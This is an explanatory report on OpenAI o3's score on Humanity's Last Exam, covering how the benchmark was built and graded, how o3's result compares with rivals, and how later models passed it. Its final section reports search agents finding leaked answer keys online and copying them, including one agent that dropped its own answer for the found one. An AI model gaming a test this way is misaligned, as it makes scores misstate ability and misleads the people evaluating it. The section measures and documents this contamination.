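# OpenAI o3's 20% Score on Humanity's Last Exam, April 2025

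## What Humanity's Last Exam tests and how it is graded

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers). It scored 20.32% on Humanity's Last Exam, which was considered at the time the best score by any model working without tools such as web search or code execution.

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is a set of 2,500 academic questions, each with a short answer that a grader can check against an answer key. Its creators are the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They released the first version in January 2025.

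Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explained in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they created the test because existing ones had become too easy. The leading models were getting more than 90% of the questions right on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a standard multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. Researchers call such a test saturated. Once all the strong models score in the nineties, the differences between them shrink to about the size of the noise, and the test is no longer much help in telling which model is better or by how much.

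### Making the questions

To attract hard questions, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper later published in *Nature*.

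Contributors had to submit an answer and a detailed solution with each question. The rules excluded open-ended questions, matters of opinion, questions about weapons of mass destruction, and questions that a quick web search could answer. Contributors could use unpublished research as a source, so some answers depend on experiments that only the contributor's laboratory has run.

Questions then went through a difficulty filter, which matters more than any other design choice for interpreting the scores. Software tested each question on the leading models of 2024 before it could be included. Questions with an image went to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions went to those four and two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-match question, where the model has to produce the answer itself, qualified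 only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could qualify if at most one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses.

Elsewhere, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes the multiple-choice rule as requiring models to do worse, on average, than random guessing. This can give a different result from the all-but-one rule. On a question with five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time. If one of six models answers correctly, the average is 17%, and the question passes under both rules. If one of four does, the average is 25%, so the question passes the all-but-one rule but fails the random-guessing rule.

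Contributors were in effect writing questions to defeat six particular models. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. That is a bit under one in five, but it is probably not a pass rate for distinct questions, because one question may account for several attempts. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

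The questions then went through two rounds of human review. The reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor refine it. This round produced about 6,000 candidates. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved or rejected each candidate. Reviewers checked that a question fitted the guidelines, but they did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

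The exam's size changed before o3's release. The abstract of the first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 3,000 questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale AI's leaderboard page, gives 2,700 public questions after review, plus a private set. The organisers then invited the public to report errors until 21 March 2025 and removed the questions with confirmed errors. If a model answered a question correctly only with a search tool, a person also checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. Replacements came from a reserve pool. On 3 April 2025, thirteen days before o3's release, the organisers fixed the public set at 2,500 questions. They reported that models scored about the same on it as on the earlier version.

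The private set exists to catch overfitting, which here means a model doing well on the public questions because they were in its training data. Anyone can download the public questions and answers, so overfitting is a concern for every model built after January 2025. But Scale Labs publishes no scores on the private set, so outsiders cannot compare them with the public scores.

### What is in the exam

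Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, the humanities and social sciences for 9%, chemistry for 7%, engineering for 4%, and other subjects for 9%. A model could therefore raise its overall score by several points by improving substantially in mathematics alone. About 14% of the questions include an image that the model must understand. The rest form the text-only subset, which researchers use to test models that cannot read images. About 24% of all questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest are exact-match.

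One published sample question is about a small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail. The bone is a sesamoid (a bone that sits inside a tendon), located where one of the tail muscles attaches. The test-taker must give the number of paired tendons it supports. Someone who has dissected hummingbirds or read the right anatomical paper could answer quickly, but anyone else would have little to reason from.

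Other kinds of sample question include translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone and identifying the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms according to recent scholarship on medieval Hebrew pronunciation. A computer science question describes a random process on a graph, and the model must pick which of five classes of graph always leads the process to settle into a uniform distribution. This question can be solved by careful reasoning. HLE tests both obscure knowledge and hard reasoning, and its single percentage score does not separate them.

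### Grading

A model gets each question with a standard prompt that requires an explanation, then an answer, then a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, judges the reply using the question and the official answer. It extracts the final answer from the reply, or records that there is none, then returns a yes or no on whether it matches the official answer, allowing a small margin of error for numerical problems. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem itself or to argue for any answer other than the official one.

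The organisers use a language model to grade answers because a plain text comparison would fail on equivalent forms, such as a fraction in the key and a decimal in the reply. The explanation is not graded, so a right answer reached by wrong reasoning gets full credit. If the key is mistaken, a right answer is marked wrong. Scale Labs cautions that a different judge or prompt could shift a model's results slightly on edge cases, such as how much precision is acceptable, and encourages anyone who reports an HLE score to document both.

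Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer matches the key. On 2,500 questions each one is worth 0.04 percentage points, and 508 right answers make 20.32%. Published scores usually carry a margin. For a model at 8.0% the margin is 1.1 points either way, which is what the textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,500) ≈ 0.011

On its leaderboard, Scale counts one model as better than another only if the lower bound of the first model's confidence interval is above the upper bound of the second's.

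Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The organisers compute it as a root mean square. They group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and square it. They then average the squared gaps, weighting each group by its size, and take the square root.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 6 (10%) right, a gap of 80 points. On the other 40 it states 50% confidence and gets 8 (20%) right, a gap of 30 points. Its accuracy is 14%, and its calibration error is √(0.6 × 0.80² + 0.4 × 0.30²), or about 65%. A model with the same accuracy that stated 14% confidence every time would have a calibration error of zero. A model with low accuracy therefore has a high calibration error only if its stated confidence is well above its accuracy. The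 judge records 100% confidence when a reply states none, which raises the calibration error a little.

### The first scores

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports these results on the final 2,500 questions for the models the organisers tested around the exam's release.

| Model | Used in the difficulty filter | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
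| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7 ± 0.6 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1 ± 0.8 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6 ± 0.8 | 88 |
| o1 | yes | 8.0 ± 1.1 | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only subset) | no | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 73 |

Phan and colleagues also tested o3-mini, the same model that serves as judge, at high reasoning effort. It scored 13.4% on the text-only subset, the best result in the exam paper and the closest thing to a baseline for o3. The calibration errors reflect worse on the models than the accuracy scores do. A model that is right 3% of the time with a calibration error of 89% must be stating about 90% confidence on most of its answers.

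The question filter lowered the accuracy figures. Four of the five models in the table had already failed all or nearly all of these questions, which was a condition for including them. GPT-4o's 2.7% is its score on the questions left after the organisers removed the ones it could answer, so it is not an estimate of how the model would do on hard expert questions in general.

Models still score above zero, mostly because they do not give the same answer every time, so a model that failed a question at submission may get it right on a second run. Models can also guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and the all-but-one rule let through some that one model could already answer. Consistent with this, the models scored higher on multiple-choice questions than on exact-match ones. The organisers chose not to keep re-running the models and deleting the questions they got right. They warn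 that small score changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The filter also affects comparisons between old and new models. For example, two equally able models might each answer 100 of 1,000 candidate questions, with 40 in common. If the organisers filter against the first model, they delete the 100 questions it answered. On the remaining 900, the first model scores 0%, while the second can still answer 60 and scores 6.7%. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and o3 were not used in the filtering, so some of their lead over GPT-4o and o1 could come from this effect, but the first results do not show how much. The effect should be smaller between models that tend to fail on the same questions, as models from the same developer may well do.

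### What a high score would mean

When they introduced the exam, Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on questions with fixed, checkable answers, and a command of current science. It would not alone suggest that a model can do research autonomously, or that it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that matches people across most intellectual work. HLE gives models questions with known answers, while much of the work in research is finding a question worth asking, and no one knows the answer in advance. Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist at the University of Delaware who contributed a question, calls a good score necessary but not sufficient for true intelligence.

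The questions are called "expert-level" because of who wrote them, and nobody appears to have measured how well experts do on the exam. Neither version of the exam paper reports a human score, and Scale Labs lists none. One person sitting the whole exam would presumably do badly, because it covers more than a hundred subjects, so a useful baseline would have to match each question with specialists other than its writer. The organisers came closest when they recruited students from top American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. They did this to audit the answer key, and they published the rate of disagreement with the key after discussion with the question writers, but not how many questions the students got right unaided.

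Human scores for HLE still circulate, though the exam's own documents don't support them. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* (2026) puts human experts at around 90% in their own domains and names no source. Another figure in circulation is 74%. Both numbers match human results on older tests. The MMLU paper estimates expert accuracy on that test at 89.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, experts scored 65%, or 74% when clear mistakes they later recognised are discounted. Someone may have carried the figures over from those tests, though that is a guess.

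## What OpenAI reported for o3 and what other measurements found

OpenAI released o3 together with o4-mini, a smaller, cheaper reasoning model, and gave two HLE scores for each. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Unveils o3 and o4-mini*, o3 scored 20.32% and o4-mini 14.28% without tools, and 24.90% and 17.70% when they could run Python code and browse the web. In the launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) said that it evaluated all models at high reasoning effort, which lets a model write more working before it answers.

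Tools added 4.6 points to o3's score, or about 115 questions, even though OpenAI counted an attempt as wrong if the model seemed to have found the answer online. In February, OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool-using agent, had already scored higher than o3 did with tools, reaching 26%, according to McKenna (2025), *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*.

OpenAI credited o3's gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. The company said it had increased both the computing power for this training and the amount of reasoning at answer time about tenfold, and that performance was still improving. The launch post's charts of cost against performance cover only GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition, so they don't show how much either change contributed to the HLE score.

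The released o3 also differs from the model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, which scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI later confirmed the difference to the test's organisers. Results for the preview are therefore weak evidence about the model tested on HLE.

### Was it a record?

On o3's 508 right answers, the 95% margin is

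1.96 × √(0.2032 × 0.7968 / 2,500) ≈ 0.0158

or about 1.6 percentage points either way, which gives a range from 18.7% to 21.9%. This covers only sampling error. Mistakes in the answer key and differences in test settings come on top.

The nearest rival was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 with a reported score of 18.8% without tools. Six days before o3's release, the top score on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, the leaderboard for the earlier version of the exam, was 18.81% ± 1.47, almost certainly the same result. Scale's leaderboard for the final 2,500 questions lists what appears to be the same model at 18.16% ± 1.51. o3 therefore led by 1.5 points by Google's figure and 2.2 by Scale's later one.

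The two models' confidence intervals overlap, so Scale's ranking rule treats them as tied. That rule is strict, and a fairer test compares o3's lead with the margin of error on the difference between the scores. If the two results are independent, that margin is √(1.58² + 1.51²), or about 2.19 points. The larger estimate of o3's lead, 2.16 points, is just below that margin, and the smaller estimate is well below it.

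But the results are not really independent, because both models answered the same questions on the final set. Only the questions that exactly one model got right help to separate them, and the standard error of the lead is roughly the square root of the number of those questions. o3 got 508 right and Gemini got 454, a lead of 54. That lead passes the 95% test if the models had at least 102 right answers in common. Two unrelated models with these scores would share about 92 by chance, and two strong models probably share many more, since some questions are easier than others. So o3's lead on the final set was probably real, though small. Confirming it would require the question-by-question results.

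The difficulty filter may also have lowered o3's score more than Gemini's, because four of the six models used to screen text-only questions came from OpenAI and only one came from Google.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the exam paper published in *Nature*, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21.6%, higher than o3's score. That figure seems to come from a later version of Gemini, so it doesn't contradict the April record.

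### Other measurements of o3

Most other measurements agree with the launch score. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published the day after the release, gives Scale AI's own results, with o3 at 20.3%. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 20.2%. The exception is RankedAGI, a site that tracks model scores. Its page *o3* lists much lower accuracy without tools.

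| Source | Date | Effort | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch figures, from AiNews | April 2025 | high | 20.32 | 24.90 |
| Han and colleagues | April 2025 | high | 20.3 | – |
| Scale Labs | August 2025 | high | 20.32 ± 1.58 | – |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | high | 20.2 | – |
| RankedAGI | undated | not stated | 14.7 | 24.3 |

The first three rows may well come from a single measurement. OpenAI's launch score and Scale's score are the same to two decimal places, so both represent the same number of right answers out of 2,500. Models vary from run to run, so two separate runs would rarely agree so exactly. OpenAI's launch figure for o4-mini, 14.28%, also matches an entry on Scale's leaderboard. Most likely, OpenAI published results from Scale's runs, or Scale published results from OpenAI's. If so, the best evidence that the result is repeatable is OpenAI's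 August figure, about 505 right answers.

OpenAI added a footnote in August saying that some numbers differed slightly from an earlier post because it had run the earlier ones on a former version of HLE. The launch scores with tools, 24.90% and 17.70%, fit this explanation better than the scores without tools. Neither is a whole number of questions out of 2,500, but out of the original 3,000 they would be 747 and 531. However, OpenAI may just have rounded them to one decimal place.

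### Where the 14.7% comes from

RankedAGI gives no source for its two figures, but both appear in a chart that OpenAI published with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Stark (2025), in *GPT-5*, copied the chart into a table, but the labels are visibly out of order, since the table lists ChatGPT Agent, which uses tools, at 6.3% with tools and 41.6% without.

The numbers make sense if one label is missing, probably the one for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, at 6.3%. Moving the labels after it down one place gives ChatGPT Agent 41.6% with tools and 23.0% without, and gives o3 24.3% with tools and 14.7% without, the same as RankedAGI's numbers for o3.

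On the same day, however, OpenAI's table for developers listed o3 at 20.2% and o4-mini at 14.7%, both without tools and at high effort. Most likely, someone put o4-mini's score in o3's place when making the chart, though this is an inference from the matching numbers. A lower effort setting could also have reduced o3's score, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of the GPT-5 launch post, notes that all models ran at high effort.

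The 24.3% is within sampling error of the 24.90% from April. Tools raised o3's score by between four and five points, although the 24.3% and the score paired with it imply a gain of almost ten.

### Calibration

The biggest change from earlier models seemed to be in calibration. Han and colleagues measured a calibration error of 34% for o3, compared with 57% for o4-mini and 83% for o1. To test whether o3's stated confidence was informative, they replaced each value with a random number between 0 and 100. The resulting error was 36%, not significantly worse than o3's own.

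o3's stated confidence was spread almost evenly across the whole range, with an average of 55%, and there was no strong relationship between how confident it was and how often it was right. o1 had claimed high confidence on nearly everything. So o3's error was lower mainly because it stated lower confidence, not because it could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Han and colleagues also ran the models on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. o3 got 96.7% right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, and its calibration error was 24%, compared with 4% for o1. So o3 was less confident in general, even on problems it nearly always got right. It did state more confidence on GSM8K than on HLE, so its confidence figures had some meaning.

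A low calibration error would not have shown that o3 rarely makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could invent every answer and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time.

### What can move the score

Reasoning effort is the most obvious setting. Scale's leaderboard has an entry at 19.20% that appears to be o3 at medium effort, about one point below its score at high effort. Effort seems to matter more for o4-mini, which scored 18.1% at high effort in Scale's test. The 14.28% entry is probably the same model at medium effort. If so, OpenAI's launch figure for o4-mini was not a high-effort score. Even OpenAI's August figure for o4-mini at high effort, 14.7%, is 3.4 points below Scale's, and sampling error can't explain a gap that large. So the close agreement on o3 doesn't guarantee that two companies testing the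 same model will get the same result.

The *Nature* paper reports that, across several reasoning models, accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of output length up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and then fell. Accuracy may have fallen partly because models write the most on the questions they find hardest.

Leaving out the questions with images can also change a score. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often mix full-set and text-only scores, and that full-set scores are generally lower. Five older models, including Claude 3 Opus, have scores from April 2025 on both Scale AI's preview leaderboard and its *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*. Their two scores differ by at most 0.3 points, and three of the five did better on the full set. The effect could be larger for a stronger model. If o3 were half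 as accurate on image questions as on text questions, its text-only score would be about 1.5 points higher than its overall score.

The version of the question set can matter much more. Scale found little change when the organisers cut the exam to 2,500 questions. But *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision that corrects faulty questions and answers, raised the full-set scores of seven newer models by 7.6 to 10.8 points. o3 was not among them, but its score could also be several points higher on the corrected set. The organisers' own revision, HLE-Rolling, may shift scores in either direction because, according to Scale Labs, it corrects errors and also replaces some easy questions with harder ones.

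There is less evidence on the judge and the prompt. On a different test, MultiChallenge, OpenAI found that GPT-4o often misgraded replies and that o3-mini graded considerably more accurately. HLE's short answers leave less room for this kind of error. When Han and colleagues prompted the models on GSM8K to explain their confidence as well as state it, o3's calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, although it didn't give the explanation, and its accuracy barely changed. o1's accuracy dropped from 96.4% to 93.3%, though they describe accuracy as unaffected for every model.

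### Why the comparison with o1 overstates progress

o1 scored 8.0% on the exam, so o3 seems to have improved on it by 12 points, or two and a half times. But o1 helped to filter the questions and o3 did not, so o1's 8.0% is largely its success rate on a second try. On new questions of the same standard, o1 would probably do better, and the gap would be smaller.

It is hard to know how much smaller the real improvement is. The closest OpenAI model not used to filter the questions is o3-mini, which scored 13.4% at high effort on the text-only subset, about seven points below o3. This comparison is also imperfect, because o3-mini is a smaller model and didn't have to answer the image questions. DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used to filter the questions either, is roughly as strong as o1 on many other reasoning tests but scored only 8.5%, which suggests that the filter's effect may be modest. The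 12-point improvement is therefore best read as an upper estimate, though most of it could still be real.

o3 could also have had an advantage if its training data included the exam. The *Nature* paper lists models released after the exam separately for this reason. RankedAGI gives o3's knowledge cutoff as June 2024, seven months before the questions became public, which makes it unlikely that o3 saw them in its main training data. A cutoff date says less about the material used in later reinforcement learning.

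Rerunning o1 and o3 on fresh questions would settle much of this, but the time to do so is running out. OpenAI has removed o3 from ChatGPT and deprecated it in the API, which outside researchers use to run its models. Once OpenAI ends API access to o3, those researchers will be unable to test it on a corrected exam and will have to rely on the 2025 measurements.

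## How later models and tool-using agents passed the score

On 2 February 2025, ten weeks before o3's release, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that the agent scored 26.6% on the exam with browsing and Python. o3 scored 24.90% with the same kinds of tools, so it never held the overall record.

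Deep Research ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimised for browsing, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). It scored higher than the finished o3, possibly because of its training and the time it spent on each query. OpenAI had trained Deep Research on hard browsing tasks, so it had learned to plan a search and backtrack when a lead failed. It also spent 5 to 30 minutes on a query, while o3 in ChatGPT typically took under a minute.

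The test conditions may have helped Deep Research too. It took the earlier exam of about 3,000 questions, before the organisers removed those that were easy to find online. That wouldn't explain the gap if OpenAI also used the older set for o3's run with tools, which seems possible from the figures. Judging by its launch posts, OpenAI also policed o3's browsing more strictly. The 1.7-point gap could also be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 points if the two runs are independent.

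### The first model to pass o3 without tools

o3's record without tools lasted 50 days. On 5 June 2025 Google released an updated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a date that SiliconANGLE's *Google revamps Gemini 2.5 Pro again, claiming superiority in coding and math* (2025) confirms. Google DeepMind listed it at 21.6% without tools, against 20.3% for o3. The company Artificial Analysis ran its own test and got 21%, as it reported in *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025).

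This was a narrow win. Scale AI's leaderboard has an entry at 21.64% ± 1.61 that is almost certainly the same model, which works out to 541 right answers against o3's 508. Scale gives both entries the same rank. The 33-answer lead would pass the 95% test if the two models had at least 383 right answers in common, or three quarters of o3's total. That is possible, but the condition is much harder to meet than the one for o3's own lead over the March version of Gemini.

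Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to clearly beat o3's score, on 9 July, 84 days after o3's release. It scored 25.4% on its own, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. A leaderboard quoted by the University of Sydney (2026) later listed it at 24.5%. Even with the lower score, the bottom of Grok 4's confidence interval (22.8%) is above the top of o3's (21.9%).

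### The two series

Scores without tools rose slowly and then in large steps. GPT-5, released in August 2025, only matched Grok 4. That month, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) noted that Google had reported 34.8% for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Outsiders couldn't check that figure because Google had not given developers access to the model. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, topped the leaderboard in January 2026 with 38.3%, 13 points ahead of second-place GPT-5.

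By 1 May 2026, Scale AI's table listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46.44% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 44.32%, according to Wikipedia's copy. Both scores are more than double o3's, but both models were less well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a calibration error of 51% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, compared with 34% for o3. Given Gemini's accuracy, an error that large means its stated confidence must have been close to 100% on most questions.

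Zoom, the video-conferencing company, compiles the tool scores after o3 from developers' own reports and includes its own system among them. The table lists the two series separately and gives the main steps in each. It dates GPT-5 to its launch in August 2025, not to December as Zoom does.

| Series | Released | Model | Score (%) | Questions | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 20.32 | full set | OpenAI, Scale AI |
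| Without tools | 5 Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 21.6 | full set | Google |
| Without tools | 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 25.4 | full set | xAI |
| Without tools | Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 34.8 | full set | Google |
| Without tools | 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3 | full set | Scale AI |
| Without tools | 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3 | full set | exam leaderboard |
| Without tools | 12 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4 | full set | Google |
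| Without tools | 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.44 | full set | Scale AI |
| Without tools | 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.32 | full set | Scale AI |
| Without tools | 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9 | full set | Anthropic |
| Without tools | 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.20 | full set | Scale AI |
| With tools | 2 Feb 2025 | Deep Research | 26.6 | earlier full set | OpenAI |
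| With tools | 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 24.90 | full set | OpenAI |
| With tools | 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 38.6 | full set | xAI |
| With tools | 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4 | full set | xAI |
| With tools | 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | 50.7 | text-only | xAI |
| With tools | 17 Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 41.6 | full set | OpenAI |
| With tools | 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 35.2 | full set | OpenAI |
| With tools | 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Heavy) | 51.0 | text-only | Moonshot AI |
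| With tools | 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8 | full set | Google |
| With tools | 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 50.0 | full set | OpenAI |
| With tools | 29 Dec 2025 | Zoom Federated AI | 53.0 | full set | Zoom |
| With tools | 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | full set | Anthropic |
| With tools | 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 58.7 | full set | OpenAI |
| With tools | 7 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7 | full set | Anthropic |
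| With tools | 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 64.5 | full set | Anthropic |

Models without tools reached similar scores about half a year after models with tools. They passed Deep Research's 26.6% in August 2025, six months after its launch, and Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% in February 2026, seven months after its launch.

Claude Opus 4.7 has two rows because its two scores differ by almost 11 points. The higher one is Anthropic's figure, as listed by There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. It might come from a difference in reasoning effort, though that is a guess. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Scale's score is slightly higher than the developer's, at 46.44% compared with Google's 44.4%. Even by Scale's lower figure for Opus 4.7, Anthropic's Opus models improved a great deal in the eleven months after May 2025, when Claude Opus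 4 scored 10.7%.

The same directory mixes the two series. It ranks Kimi K2.6 first, at 54.0%, above Opus 4.7 at 46.9%. But Zoom lists 54.0% as Kimi K2.6's score with tools, and Opus 4.7 has 54.7% with tools.

Scores on the original exam become scarce after July 2026. Scale Labs now ranks models from that autumn, such as Gemini 4 Argon, on HLE-Diamond, a later version of the exam.

### Did models pass 50% by the end of 2025?

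The exam's creators wrote at its release that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. They had tested models without tools, so the forecast most naturally refers to scores without tools. Interpreted that way, it was wrong, since the best score on the leaderboard in January 2026 was 38.3%. Live Science reported that the highest score as of 12 February was 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think, but that was the record only for models without tools. The same model scored 53.4% with tools.

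With tools, the forecast narrowly came true. Grok 4 Heavy passed 50% in July 2025 on the text-only subset. On the full set, OpenAI reported 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, but the unrounded score could be slightly above or below 50%. The first score clearly above 50% was Zoom's 53.0%, two days before the deadline. Zoom's system uses several companies' models, and Zoom measured the score itself.

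Models without tools seem to have crossed the line later in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the best score on the exam at 55%. Its figures for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match those models' scores without tools, so the 55% was probably also achieved without tools.

McKenna quoted a bolder forecast from Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, who wrote in February 2025 that the exam could be saturated within 12 months. A year later, the best score with tools was 55.0%, from the company Poetiq. That was still far from the 90%-plus scores at which MMLU had stopped being useful.

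### How tools raise scores

Where developers have reported scores for the same model with and without tools, tools usually add between 5 and 13 points. Grok 4 gained 13.2, GPT-5.5 gained 10.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 7.0. o3 gained less, at 4.6 points.

Some of the gain comes from looking things up. On questions like the one about the hummingbird's tail, a model that can search may find the right paper.

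Tools also help with computation. A model without tools has to do long arithmetic or check hundreds of cases in words, and a single mistake can make the answer wrong. With Python, it can write a short program instead. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, o3 scored 88.9% in a single attempt without tools, and OpenAI reported 98.4% with Python. The gain on HLE's mathematics problems is likely to be smaller, because many of them need an idea more than a calculation.

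Agents can also make several attempts and choose among them. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The system still has to pick the right answer, commonly by taking the most frequent one. This works well if the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the wrong ones are all different, but it does worse than a single try if the same wrong answer comes up 50% of the time.

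Grok 4 Heavy runs multiple agents that produce solutions in parallel and then choose one through something like a group discussion, according to Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4*. With tools, it scores 5.8 points higher than ordinary Grok 4. On the text-only subset, the "Heavy" versions of Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch show almost the same gain, at 6.1 and 5.4 points respectively. Repeated attempts don't require search or code, so a model "without tools" can use them too, and they probably contribute to Gemini's Deep Think scores.

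Tongyi DeepResearch is a useful example because its base model is public and researchers can read every step it takes. The agent reasons about what it needs, queries a search engine or opens a page, reads the result, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 149 medical and related questions from HLE, where it took about 14 turns per question.

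The base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got 19 of the 149 questions right (12.75%). The agent with its search switched off got 23 (15.44%), so the extra training helped a little. With search on, it got 37 (24.83%). The whole system gained 12 points over its base model, more than three quarters of that from web search. The sample is small, and the relative gains from training and search would probably be different on mathematics questions.

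### Agents that find the answers online

An agent with web access can also find the exam. The questions and answers are public, and people have copied them to other sites and discussed them in papers and blog posts. If an agent finds a question with its answer during a test, it can copy the answer. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

When OpenAI tested o3 with browsing, it blocked domains where it had seen the model cheat. It also used a second reasoning model to check each full attempt for pages whose main purpose was to give the exact answer to that question, such as a grading key or a leaked solution. Papers, manuals and reputable articles were acceptable, even if they contained the answer. OpenAI counted every flagged attempt as wrong.

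Most of the flagged attempts involved problems whose exact solution was on several websites unrelated to HLE, so some of the exam's questions were evidently less original than its rules intended. The penalty may also have denied o3 credit for a few questions that it could have solved by itself. OpenAI did not publish the number of flagged attempts, so the size of the correction is unknown. The Deep Research launch post mentions blocked websites only in connection with GAIA, a different test.

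In May and June 2025, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI ran three Perplexity search agents on the exam and logged every source the agents retrieved. They flagged a question as contaminated if the web address of any retrieved source contained both "huggingface" and "hle". The exam's creators restrict access to their own copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some of these users had removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a test out of their training data.

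| Agent | Questions with a usable reply | Contaminated | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 2,500 | 84 | 3.36 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 2,497 | 86 | 3.44 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 2,379 | 80 | 3.36 |

Accuracy on the contaminated questions was more than 10 points higher for Sonar Pro and 20 points higher for Sonar Deep Research. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found the official one, and dropped its own. To check whether the contaminated questions were simply easier, the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which shows that the leaked answers had raised the scores.

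The effect on the whole exam is small. If the 15% means percentage points, a loss of 15 points on 84 questions is about 13 correct answers out of 2,500, or half a point. Even if an agent would have missed every contaminated question without the leak, its score would fall by at most 3.4 points.

The web address check misses copies on other sites, so the team also limited the agents to pages from before the exam's release. Scores fell but stayed well above those without search. Newer pages therefore seem to help, and some may contain leaked answers. The date filter depends on incomplete metadata, so this test can't separate leaks from ordinary sources.

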